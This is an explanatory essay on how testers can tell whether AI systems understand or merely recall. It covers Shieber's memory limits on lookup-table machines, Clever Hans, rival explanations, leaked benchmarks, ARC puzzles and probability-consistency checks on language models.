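Even that limit is too high, because a signal from the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. If the memory must be close enough for its contents to reach the machine before the test ends, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. The table below gives Shieber's times and the number of words someone could speak in each.

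| Memory | Longest test | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 37 seconds | 122 |
| Same density, near enough for signals to arrive during the test | 27 seconds | 90 |
| One mile in radius, same density | 23 seconds | 77 |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds | 19 |

Changing the assumptions barely changes the limits, because the required memory grows exponentially with the length of the test. A universe ten times as old would have a thousand times the volume, but it could only store the answers for a test 0.6 seconds longer. The time limits would be longer for a typed test, because people type more slowly than they speak, but the limits in words would be the same.

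Block had suggested that no such limit would apply if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, since a recording of any length might then fit inside a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that, according to work on quantum gravity, the surface area of a region limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. Using surface area instead of volume lowers the limit to about 18 seconds. He also calculates that even if he had underestimated the universe's capacity by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table could cover only about 800 words.

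Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) concludes that a machine with memorised answers would run out of replies within seconds, too soon for the conversation to count as a Turing test. This supports Copeland's view that Turing needed only a claim about machines that could exist. An examiner only ever tests such machines, and can safely ignore one that would not fit in the universe. Shieber's conclusion does not refute Block's point about definitions, which never depended on building the machine.

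### From a sample of questions to a capacity

The size limit alone does not rule out that a particular system stores its answers. A judge can ask only a limited number of questions, and the answers to a few hundred fit in a very small file. The stored answers would exceed the capacity of the universe only if the machine also had to be ready for all the questions the judge did not ask. Shieber therefore needs a way to infer from the answers a judge has seen how the machine would answer other questions, and he borrows one from computer science.

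In an interactive proof, one party convinces another of something by repeatedly answering unpredictable challenges. Shieber gives an example with two large networks of dots and lines. Peter says that the networks have different structures, which Victoria cannot check herself because it would take too much computation. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one network, redraws it with all the dots moved and the labels removed, and asks Peter which one it was. If the structures differ and Peter can compare them, he will always know. If they are the same, the new drawing fits both networks equally well and he can only guess, with one chance in 1,024 of being right ten times in a row. Victoria can make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the test, though she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense. The method works only if she chooses at random and keeps her choice secret.

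Shieber treats a test of conversation in a similar way. Suppose a system can answer at most half of all possible questions, and a tester asks it *k* questions drawn at random. The tester should expect at least *k*/2 wrong answers. To score above 75%, the system must give fewer than *k*/4 wrong answers, at most half the expected number. By a standard result, the Chernoff bound, if the expected number of wrong answers is μ, the chance of falling short of it by a fraction δ or more is at most e^(-μδ²/2). With μ = *k*/2 and δ = 1/2, this is e^(-*k*/16).

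The bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 140 million for 300. (Shieber gives 1 in 10 billion for 300, which does not follow from his formula.) The exact probability for 100 questions is much lower than the bound, at well below one in a million.

A tester can choose other percentages, but the number of questions needed depends heavily on the gap between them. If a system must be able to answer 80% of all questions to count as having the capacity, and the pass mark is 85%, Shieber's general formula gives e^(-*k*/160). The tester then needs ten times as many questions for the same assurance.

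If a system scores above 75% on several hundred randomly drawn one-minute conversations, then it can handle more than half of all such conversations, unless something extremely improbable has happened. There are about 2^1000 such conversations, so a table covering half of them would need about 2^999 entries, but the universe has room for only about 2^610 bits. The system must therefore have some way of producing replies that nobody stored individually.

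Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument but has not shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. He adds that some other argument against the test might succeed.

### Partial recall and shortcuts

Shieber's calculation assumes that the tester draws questions at random from everything anyone could ask. No real judge does this. People tend to ask the same things, and most of the games in Jones and Bergen's experiments included small talk. A machine could store good replies to the most common questions and do well with ordinary judges, even if those replies covered only a tiny fraction of all possible conversations.

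A tester can draw truly random questions from a narrower class, such as the addition of two five-digit numbers. There are 8.1 billion of these sums, and a table of all the answers would take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, so a perfect score on a random sample would not rule out a table. With twenty-digit numbers, there are about 8 × 10^39 sums. Even Shieber's one-mile memory at realistic density could hold less than a billionth of the answers, so a high score would rule out a complete table. But a pocket calculator with a large enough display would also get every sum right by following a fixed rule for carrying digits, and it could not explain why the order of the two numbers makes no difference. A high score shows that the system can add, which is only part of understanding addition.

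Rules of this kind can also shrink a table of conversations. In McDermott's example, a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall the name. Instead of storing a separate conversation for every possible name, a program can save whatever follows "My name is" and insert it in the later reply. Block thought that a fairly small set of recorded conversations, combined with "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's, might do as well in a Turing test as most people. McDermott objected that such devices would barely shrink so large a table, and that shrinking it enough would require serious research on language and knowledge. In 2013 he was confident that no chatbot could pass the test. Language models have since passed versions of it, after much research of that kind, but a pass does not show how much they rely on tricks rather than general methods.

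A machine can also get its answers from someone else during the test. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves. The judges have a sensible conversation with each other, and the program contributes nothing to it. A tester can guard against this by cutting the system off from other people and machines, or by treating anything it can consult as part of the system under test.

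Unlike the judge, people who only read a transcript can't know whether the judge chose the questions freely or kept to subjects the system was known to handle well, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo". Secrecy matters as much here as it did for Victoria's coin toss, and a question that has appeared in a model's training text is no longer secret.

Shieber's figures also allow an estimate of how much a language model could have stored. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10^13 bits of memory. A complete table of that size would cover only about nine words of conversation, so a model that keeps giving sensible replies to new and varied questions is not Block's machine. But at five bits a word, the same memory could hold more than 60 billion separate fifty-word answers. The model could recall some answers, work out others by a general method and guess the rest from the wording, and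 its overall score would not show which it had done on any particular question.

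## Writing rival explanations and questions that separate them

A tester who receives a right answer can ask what besides understanding would have produced it. Each alternative, such as recall of a stored answer or a guess from the wording, is a rival explanation. If a system relying on that alternative would answer some other question differently from one that understands, the tester can ask that question and see which explanation the answer fits.

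### Moor, Stalker and rival explanations

Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, treated a pass in Turing's game as inductive evidence of thinking, which new facts can overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from his later paper *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), in which a machine passes the test but turns out to have been operated remotely by a human. Moor saw a similar advantage in treating a pass as evidence when the machine is Block's, which gives recorded replies. As Proudfoot explains, if a pass is only evidence, nobody who knows about the recordings has to call the machine intelligent.

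Douglas Stalker replied to Moor in *Why Machines Can't Think* (1978) that a computer's program and physical parts might explain everything it typed just as well as thought would. The performance would then give no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

Stalker's objection applies to evidence of any kind. Someone who knows the geography of Texas will say "Austin", and so will someone who has read the quiz book, so the answer does not favour either explanation. But an account of a computer's program and parts may not compete with understanding. An account of a person's brain cells would also fit everything the person said, and the person might still understand what they were saying. No question could separate such an account from understanding, because it fits every possible answer. Testers need rival explanations that are specific enough to be wrong. "It has read the quiz book" is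 a good one because it implies that the system will fail on a question about Houston.

### The procedure

A tester can turn this into a routine:

1. Say what the system is supposed to understand, and pick a question about it that the system answers well.
2. List the ways it could have given that answer without understanding.
3. For each one, work out how the system would answer other questions on the subject.
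4. Choose probes, which are questions to which the explanations predict different answers.
5. Give each probe a control question, which differs from it in one respect, to show what the answer depends on.
6. Write down the predictions, and only then ask the questions.

The timing of the last step matters because a tester who has already seen the answers can make almost any of them fit a favourite explanation.

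Some rivals come up so often that a tester can start from a standard list.

| How a right answer could arise | What this predicts |
|---|---|
| The system recalls it | Worse results on an equally hard question that nobody has published |
| A cue in the wording gives it away | Good results even without the information needed to answer, as long as the cue remains |
| The examiner gives it away | Worse results when the examiner does not know the answer |
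| A narrower rule happens to give the same result | Failure where the narrow rule and the correct one disagree |
| Someone or something else supplies it | Worse results without web search and other outside help |

Cues in the wording can be as slight as a single word. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) describes an AI system that matched people on a reasoning test partly because answer choices containing the word "not" were more likely to be correct. A tester who suspected this could show the system the answer choices without the question. A system that reasons from the question should then score no better than chance, while one that relies on "not" should do as well as before.

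### Clever Hans

The best-known case of an examiner giving the answers away is that of Clever Hans, a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten. Hans became famous in Germany in 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. He also seemed to read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained how the horse did it.

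Pfungst began by asking Hans questions to which nobody present knew the answer. He held up a number card that the horse could see but the people could not, and asked Hans to tap the number. Hans was right in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. When the card showed an 8 that von Osten could not see, Hans tapped 14. He tapped 8 once von Osten had seen the card.

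To test whether the horse Hans could add, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each test knowing the total, he got 29 of 31 right. If Hans could add, his score should not have depended on whether the questioner knew the answer.

These control questions showed that Hans depended on the questioner, but not how. Von Osten believed that the horse could hear questions that a person merely thought. Pfungst found that Hans answered just as well when Pfungst did not even think the question. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

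Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements deliberately. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the 14th tap, Hans answered 14.

Weaker controls had misled earlier observers. With smaller blinders, Pfungst often could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and the horse was right in 72% of those doubtful cases. Anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner. Bystanders could also give Hans the answer. He correctly gave the day of the week for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was present, knew the answers for those four.

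Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, use the story to argue that researchers should test other explanations before crediting an AI system with a human-like ability. A typed test removes head movements, but an examiner can still leak the answer. An examiner who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers tells the system when to change its answer. One who follows a fixed script, or does not know the answers, cannot give this cue.

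### A worked example with melting ice

Many physics books and websites answer the question "Does the water level change when floating ice melts?" with the stock answer, no, and usually give the reason. A machine that answers correctly, even with a good explanation, may therefore be repeating memorized text.

A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. A 180 g block of ice in fresh water pushes aside 180 g of water, which takes up 180 cm³. When the ice melts, it becomes 180 cm³ of water and fills that space, so the level stays the same.

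Now suppose the same block floats in salt water with a density of 1.025 g/cm³, about that of the sea. It still pushes aside 180 g, but 180 g of this denser water takes up only 175.6 cm³. The ice melts into 180 cm³ of fresh water, so the total below the surface grows by about 4.4 cm³ and the level rises. (This ignores a very small change in volume when fresh and salt water mix.)

Now suppose the block is back in fresh water with a stone frozen inside it. The stone weighs 13.5 g and has a volume of 5 cm³. The block and stone together weigh 193.5 g, so they push aside 193.5 cm³ of water while they float. After the ice melts, the stone sinks and takes up only 5 cm³. The meltwater adds 180 cm³, for a total of 185 cm³, so the level falls as if 8.5 cm³ of water had been removed.

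One formula covers all these cases. If the ice weighs *m* grams, the stone weighs *s* grams and has a volume of *v* cm³, and the surrounding water has a density of ρ, the change in cm³ is *m* + *v* − (*m* + *s*)/ρ.

A tester can compare this explanation with two rivals. The first is that the system recalls the stock answer. The second is that it relies on a cue in the wording, so that when a question mentions something besides ice and water, it answers that the level rises, because adding things to a glass usually raises the level.

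| 180 g of floating ice melts | Recall | Cue in the wording | Grasp of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fresh water | No change | No change | No change |
| In salt water | No change | Rises | Rises (4.4 cm³) |
| In fresh water, with the stone inside | No change | Rises | Falls (8.5 cm³) |

Most people would ask the fresh-water question, but it cannot separate any of the explanations. The salt-water question identifies a system that relies on recall, but it cannot distinguish one that follows the cue from one that understands, because both will get it right. Only the question about the stone has a different answer in every column.

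The salt-water and stone versions are also popular puzzles, however, so a language model may have memorised that salt makes the level rise and a stone makes it fall. A tester can check this by replacing the stone with a 13.5 g piece of wood. The wood floats before and after the ice melts, so it pushes aside 13.5 cm³ of fresh water throughout, and the level does not change. A system that has learnt "an object in the ice means the level falls" will get this wrong.

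The tester can also combine salt water with a stone frozen in the ice. When the ice melts in water of density 1.025 g/cm³, the level falls by the equivalent of 3.8 cm³. In a much saltier brine, with a density of 1.10 g/cm³, it rises by the equivalent of 9.1 cm³. The two questions differ only in one number. A system that relies only on the words "salt" and "stone" will give the same answer to both, so it must get at least one wrong.

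A system might still be applying a memorised formula without knowing why it works. The tester could then describe a net that holds the ice completely under fresh water. Someone who understands the formula can see that it no longer applies, because a submerged object pushes aside its own volume of water instead of its own weight. Ice has a density of about 0.917 g/cm³, so the block takes up 196 cm³. It shrinks by about 16 cm³ when it melts, which lowers the water level.

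This process never has to end, because a tester can always think of another rival. Each well-chosen question eliminates some explanations but leaves all those that predicted the system's answer, including any that nobody has thought of. It also helps to ask for the direction and the amount separately. A system that answers "falls" and then gives 9.5 cm³ has probably slipped in its arithmetic, which matters much less here than getting the direction wrong.

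### Winograd schemas

In the 2010s, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a well-known replacement for the Turing test that uses pairs of questions differing in a single detail. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators.

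Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the pairing helps because a cue that does not depend on the changed word, such as "choose the nearest noun", points to the same party in both sentences and so is wrong in one. The test used one sentence chosen at random from each pair, so such a cue would be right only half the time.

Levesque also excluded pairs that a machine could solve with simpler knowledge. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails as a test because pills cannot be pregnant. A sentence in which a racecar overtakes a school bus "because it was going so fast" also fails, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

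At a public contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. The successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on further problems of this kind. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped create the test, conclude that solving it does not show that a system can reason with common sense.

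The pairing had ruled out only cues that do not depend on the changed word. A model that has read enough text might still associate fearing violence with officials and advocating it with protesters, without working out why anyone would refuse a permit. Levesque had tried to exclude such associations, but his rule was hard to apply because, as Kocijan and colleagues point out, he did not say which body of text a tester should search for words that appear together.

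The test also had a fixed form, so engineers could prepare for it. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the sentences, that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. Others suggested asking systems to explain their choices, which would at least have shown whether they could connect the permit with the violence.

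### Leaked and altered questions

Most of Davis's sentences have been on the web for over a decade, so a current model may have memorized them. No machine could store answers to every conversation, but it does not need to if the tester uses questions from its training text. The answers are then replayable, meaning someone could have recorded them before the test for the machine to play back.

Leaks are hard to detect from outside. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023, it searched the training text for parts of the test questions, but Mitchell points out that this misses questions that are similar but not identical. Critics found better evidence by comparing programming problems from different dates. GPT-4, whose training text ended in 2021, did much better on problems published before 2021 than on later ones. If it had solved both sets by the same general method, the date should not have mattered,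 unless the later problems were harder.

A tester can keep questions private, write new ones or alter old ones. Davis has kept 60 further sentences unpublished. Other researchers cannot check private questions for mistakes, and anyone who uses them to test a company's model over the internet has to send them to that company.

Altering an existing question takes less work. In 2023 Mitchell rewrote an exam question that ChatGPT had answered well, keeping the concept the same, and ChatGPT gave an incoherent reply. Researchers at Apple did this on a larger scale in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), using templates based on a public set of school arithmetic problems. The models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were small, reduced scores by up to 65%, and some models subtracted those five kiwis from the total.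 These results are for models from 2024 and earlier.

More recent studies have used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The choice of digits is arbitrary, so a solver that has grasped the rule should not depend on which digits are used.

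In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". On the original ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On a harder successor set, it fell from 23% to 17% and from 23% to 13%. They call the experiment preliminary and think the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits by training on ARC puzzles.

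This drop may also have a rival explanation, which is that rows of punctuation marks are harder for a language model to read, whatever it has been trained on. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from arithmetic, where models made mistakes with large numbers because of how software divided the digits into tokens, and did much better when it divided them differently. A useful control would keep the digits but swap them around, so that every 2 becomes a 7, for instance. If the score still fell, unfamiliar symbols could not be the reason.

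Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates new puzzles, partly because the older ones had been public since 2023. The program combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as recolouring every object inside a rectangle. The team made 1,600 puzzles covering 16 concepts, including "inside and outside" and "same and different". They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or examples that fitted more than one rule. Without such checks, a tester may mistake a flaw in a new question for a failure by the system.

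Each puzzle had three worked examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model that Mondorf and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of the test grids. Every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either found the right rule or solved none of the grids, it would solve all ten about as often as it solved any one of them. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. The actual result lies in between, so the models seem to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly successful one for others.

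Slips could also account for some of the difference. A model that always used the right rule but miscopied one grid in ten would get all ten grids in a set right only 35% of the time. To separate these explanations, a tester has to find out what rule the model was using.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues did this by asking for the rule as well as the grid. They gave 480 of the older, hand-made puzzles on the same 16 concepts to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, and compared the models with people from an earlier study. Co-author Mitchell lists the paper as accepted for the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

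The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fitted all the examples but relied on something else. A wrong rule did not fit the examples, though it might still give the right grid by chance. The last four columns of the table divide up each solver's right grids.

| Solver | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
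|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

The model o3 got slightly more grids right than people did. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people (9% if unclassified rules are left out).

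In one puzzle, the solver had to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude proposed finding the colours that appeared least often, putting their code numbers in order and taking the second lowest. This rule gave the right answer on the test. A row coded 5, 1, 8 would separate the two rules, because the middle colour is 1 and the second lowest number is 5. A tester who reads the model's rule can use it to choose the next question.

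A model asked for its rule may state one and use another. Beger and colleagues found that the grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined. Classifying the rules also took some judgement. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. The models also varied between runs. In three runs on 48 tasks, they produced the same class of rule every time in only a little over half of the cases.

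The comparison with people is less secure. People saw coloured pictures, while the models in the table received digits, and people given digits might have found some of the same numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are questioning the assumption that a high score on the digit version shows human-like abstraction, and the models' rules are evidence against it whatever people would have done.

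It is also debatable whether an unintended rule is a failure to understand. The researchers do not call such rules incorrect, since they fit everything the solver has seen. A few examples always allow more than one rule, and the designers relied on people to prefer simple rules about objects. But a system that follows the code numbers has not grasped what the puzzle was about, and will give wrong answers when the numbers change.

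Scores can also understate a model's understanding. When the models received pictures instead of digits, o3 produced the right grid in only 29% of tasks but stated the intended rule in 40%, so it could often work out what to do but failed to draw the result. A tester who looked only at the grids would have underestimated o3's understanding with pictures, although they would have overestimated it with digits.

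### Answers that nobody had

Recall cannot explain a right answer that did not exist before the system produced it. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had a proof before, so Claude could not have found one in its training text.

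The case doesn't show how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A tester interested only in Claude would want to know what it could do without that guidance.

A new answer also rules out only one rival explanation, that the machine memorized the answer, since a program that follows a fixed rule for addition can produce sums nobody has worked out. No such simple rule is known for proving famous conjectures, so a proof of one is much better evidence of understanding the subject than a new sum. To learn more, an examiner could ask which steps would fail if one of the proof's assumptions were weaker, or whether the same method works for a related problem.

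The proof is very weak evidence of how Claude answers ordinary questions. A mathematician who can prove new theorems still recalls that seven eights are 56, and a model that can do original mathematics may still recite the stock answer about floating ice. The versions with the stone, the wood and the brine can help show whether the model also understands why the water level stays the same.

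## Checking whether the answers express one consistent view

Anyone who holds a view is committed to what follows from it. If whales are mammals, then they are not fish, they breathe air, and their calves drink milk. A system that had only stored the sentence "Whales are mammals" might still answer yes when asked whether whales are fish. A tester can therefore ask several questions related to the same view and check whether the answers could all be true at once.

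Consistency can be checked even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) imagine a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, the forecaster must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win without doing so. If the forecaster says 30%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, though the check does not show which.

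A system that contradicts itself may still understand something about the subject. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. If a position has no pawns and no castling, turning or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. The researchers turned or mirrored 200,000 such positions. The program's evaluation, which runs from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

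### The same question in other words

The simplest check is to reword the question, which should not change the answer. Fluri and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two different wordings whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports would fall below 50% by 2035. The new wording must keep the meaning, and even replacing "by 2035" with "in 2035" would make it a different question.

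Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer exactly the same question differently the second time. To measure this, the researchers repeated identical questions four times. Randomness explained less than 20% of the large differences they had found between rewordings, so most of the differences came from the wording.

Passing this check is weak evidence of understanding. A system that gives the stock answer about floating ice whenever a question contains the words "ice" and "melts" will give the same answer to most rewordings.

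### A claim and its negation

If a system answers yes to "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?", it should answer no when asked whether half or fewer will be. If it gives probabilities instead, they should add up to 1.

Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.70 to a claim and 0.45 to its negation. Each probability can serve as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Someone who buys both tickets pays 1.15 and gets back 1, because exactly one of the two statements is true, so the buyer is certain to lose 0.15. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.20, someone who sold both tickets would take in 0.90 and pay out 1, a certain loss of 0.10.

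A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives a general formula for the total payoff. For each claim, let *q* be the price of a ticket and *s* the number bought (negative for tickets sold). The total payoff is the sum of *s* × (1 − *q*) for the claims that turn out true and *s* × (−*q*) for the rest. A Dutch book exists if some choice of *s* for each claim makes this total negative in every possible outcome. The size of the loss means little by itself, because doubling the bets doubles it.

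Imel and Jin (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, ran this check on three small open models. In their simulation, a model sees its own earlier estimate and those of its neighbours, then gives a new probability. When the researchers reversed the claim, they also subtracted these estimates from 1 to keep the information the same. Across 2,304 such cases, Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its reverse added up to 1.18 on average instead of 1, so it tended to favour whichever claim it was shown. All three models also failed on simple cases with two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. The mismatch was two to ten times as large as the change caused by rewording.

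Randomness can produce a mismatch here as well. Imel and Jin imagine a system that answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, both for a claim and for its negation. Its average answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, but if a tester asks each question only once, the sum will differ from 1 by 0.3 on average. The tester should ask both questions repeatedly and check whether the averages add up to 1. The tester should still report wide variation, because users will usually ask only once.

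### What an answer implies

Many claims have consequences that are easy to check. The men's 100-metre world record can only get faster, so a forecast for 2036 should not be slower than one for 2032. Two claims also cannot be more likely to both be true than either is alone. Suppose a system gives 0.30 to "The town will flood" and 0.40 to "There will be heavy rain and the town will flood", and a bettor uses these probabilities as prices for tickets that pay 1 if the claim is true. If the bettor sells a ticket on the first claim and buys one on the second, they pay 0.10 overall. If it rains heavily and the town floods, the two payouts cancel out. If the town floods without heavy rain, the bettor has to pay out another 1. If the town doesn't flood, neither ticket pays, so the bettor loses at least 0.10 in every case.

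People make this mistake too. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the "conjunction fallacy", in which people who read about a politically active woman called Linda judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They presumably understood both descriptions, but a tester who demanded perfect consistency would have to conclude that they didn't. It therefore helps to ask people the same questions for comparison.

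A more demanding check uses conditional probabilities, which measure how likely one thing is if another happens. If a team has a 0.5 chance of reaching the final and a 0.4 chance of winning it if it gets there, its chance of winning the tournament must be 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Bayes' rule follows from the same idea. The chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B, because both are the chance that A and B happen together.

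Fluri and colleagues scored each kind of inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations. The table shows their results, which are no longer current.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Quantities that can only rise or fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers took the square root of the difference for Bayes' rule. A gap of just over 0.04 therefore counted as a strong violation, while a negation pair had to be off by more than 0.20. GPT-4 still improved much less on Bayes' rule than on the other checks.

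None of these checks works on a vague answer such as "It depends on many factors", because it contradicts nothing. A tester has to ask for something definite, such as a number or a choice between two options.

### Consistent answers without a view

A definite number can be just as uninformative. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything will pass several checks. By their formulas, it would pass seven of the ten they used, including rewording and negation. It would fail the conditional check, which would require an answer of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it would answer 0.5.

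Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from 2024 language models on questions about events after the models' training. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a standard kind of market. For probabilities *p* and *q* of a claim and its negation, this profit is −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)), which is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. The profit is 0.010 for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.024 for 0.70 and 0.45. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is 0.057, although the sum is off by only 0.10. A small gap matters more near 0 or 1. Here, the forecast of 0.89 for the claim implies 0.11 for its negation, which is eleven times the forecast of 0.01.

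A check counted as failed if the profit was at least 0.01. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks on questions from prediction websites and 52% on questions from news articles. It failed about a quarter of the checks on two claims joined by "and". These checks are easier to pass because they allow a range of answers.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but this depended on the consistency check. Inconsistency in conditional probabilities had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively, so passing the negation check was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the link may exist because better models do better at everything.

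Making a system pass a particular check does not give it a better view. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent in other ways. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A tester should therefore keep some kinds of check secret from the developers.

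### Results on models from 2026

Simple checks find inconsistencies in the strongest current models much less often. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (October 2026) gave seven models short sets of records and asked for several related probabilities, each in a separate conversation. In one example, newspapers with different track records disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The records imply a 0.258 chance that one of the papers, the *Gazette*, is careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure implied by its answers to the other questions.

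The two figures differed by 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models did well on the simpler check that the probabilities of all possibilities add up to 1, each with a median error of 0.02 or less. They were also nearly exact when the records stated every probability and the problem was a plain calculation, but this consistency may show only that a model can apply a formula. The models did worse when the records used words such as "usually" and the question linked several claims.

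Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average mismatch. GLM's mismatch mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's tended to persist across wordings, which suggests that its judgements conflicted. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 83 cases.

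DeepSeek V4-Pro answered the parts of one question correctly but gave an overall figure that contradicted them. The question concerned 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had chosen some to charge slowly, mostly from the older line, which did better with slow charging. The model correctly gave the share of batteries from each line and how well each line's batteries lasted when charged slowly. Together these imply that 60.5% of all the batteries would have lasted well if charged slowly. When asked for that figure directly, the model gave 67.35%, which is the share that lasted well among only the batteries that technicians had charged slowly.

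Within every model, larger mismatches went with larger errors, partly because two answers that disagree cannot both be close to the truth. Models that wrote longer reasoning before answering were not more consistent.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found substantial inconsistency in forecasts of stock returns, again measured by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. The inconsistency increased when the events had more logical connections, and adding irrelevant details could make it ten times as large. A tester can therefore ask the same questions with and without a detail that should make no difference.

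### Stating a rule and applying it

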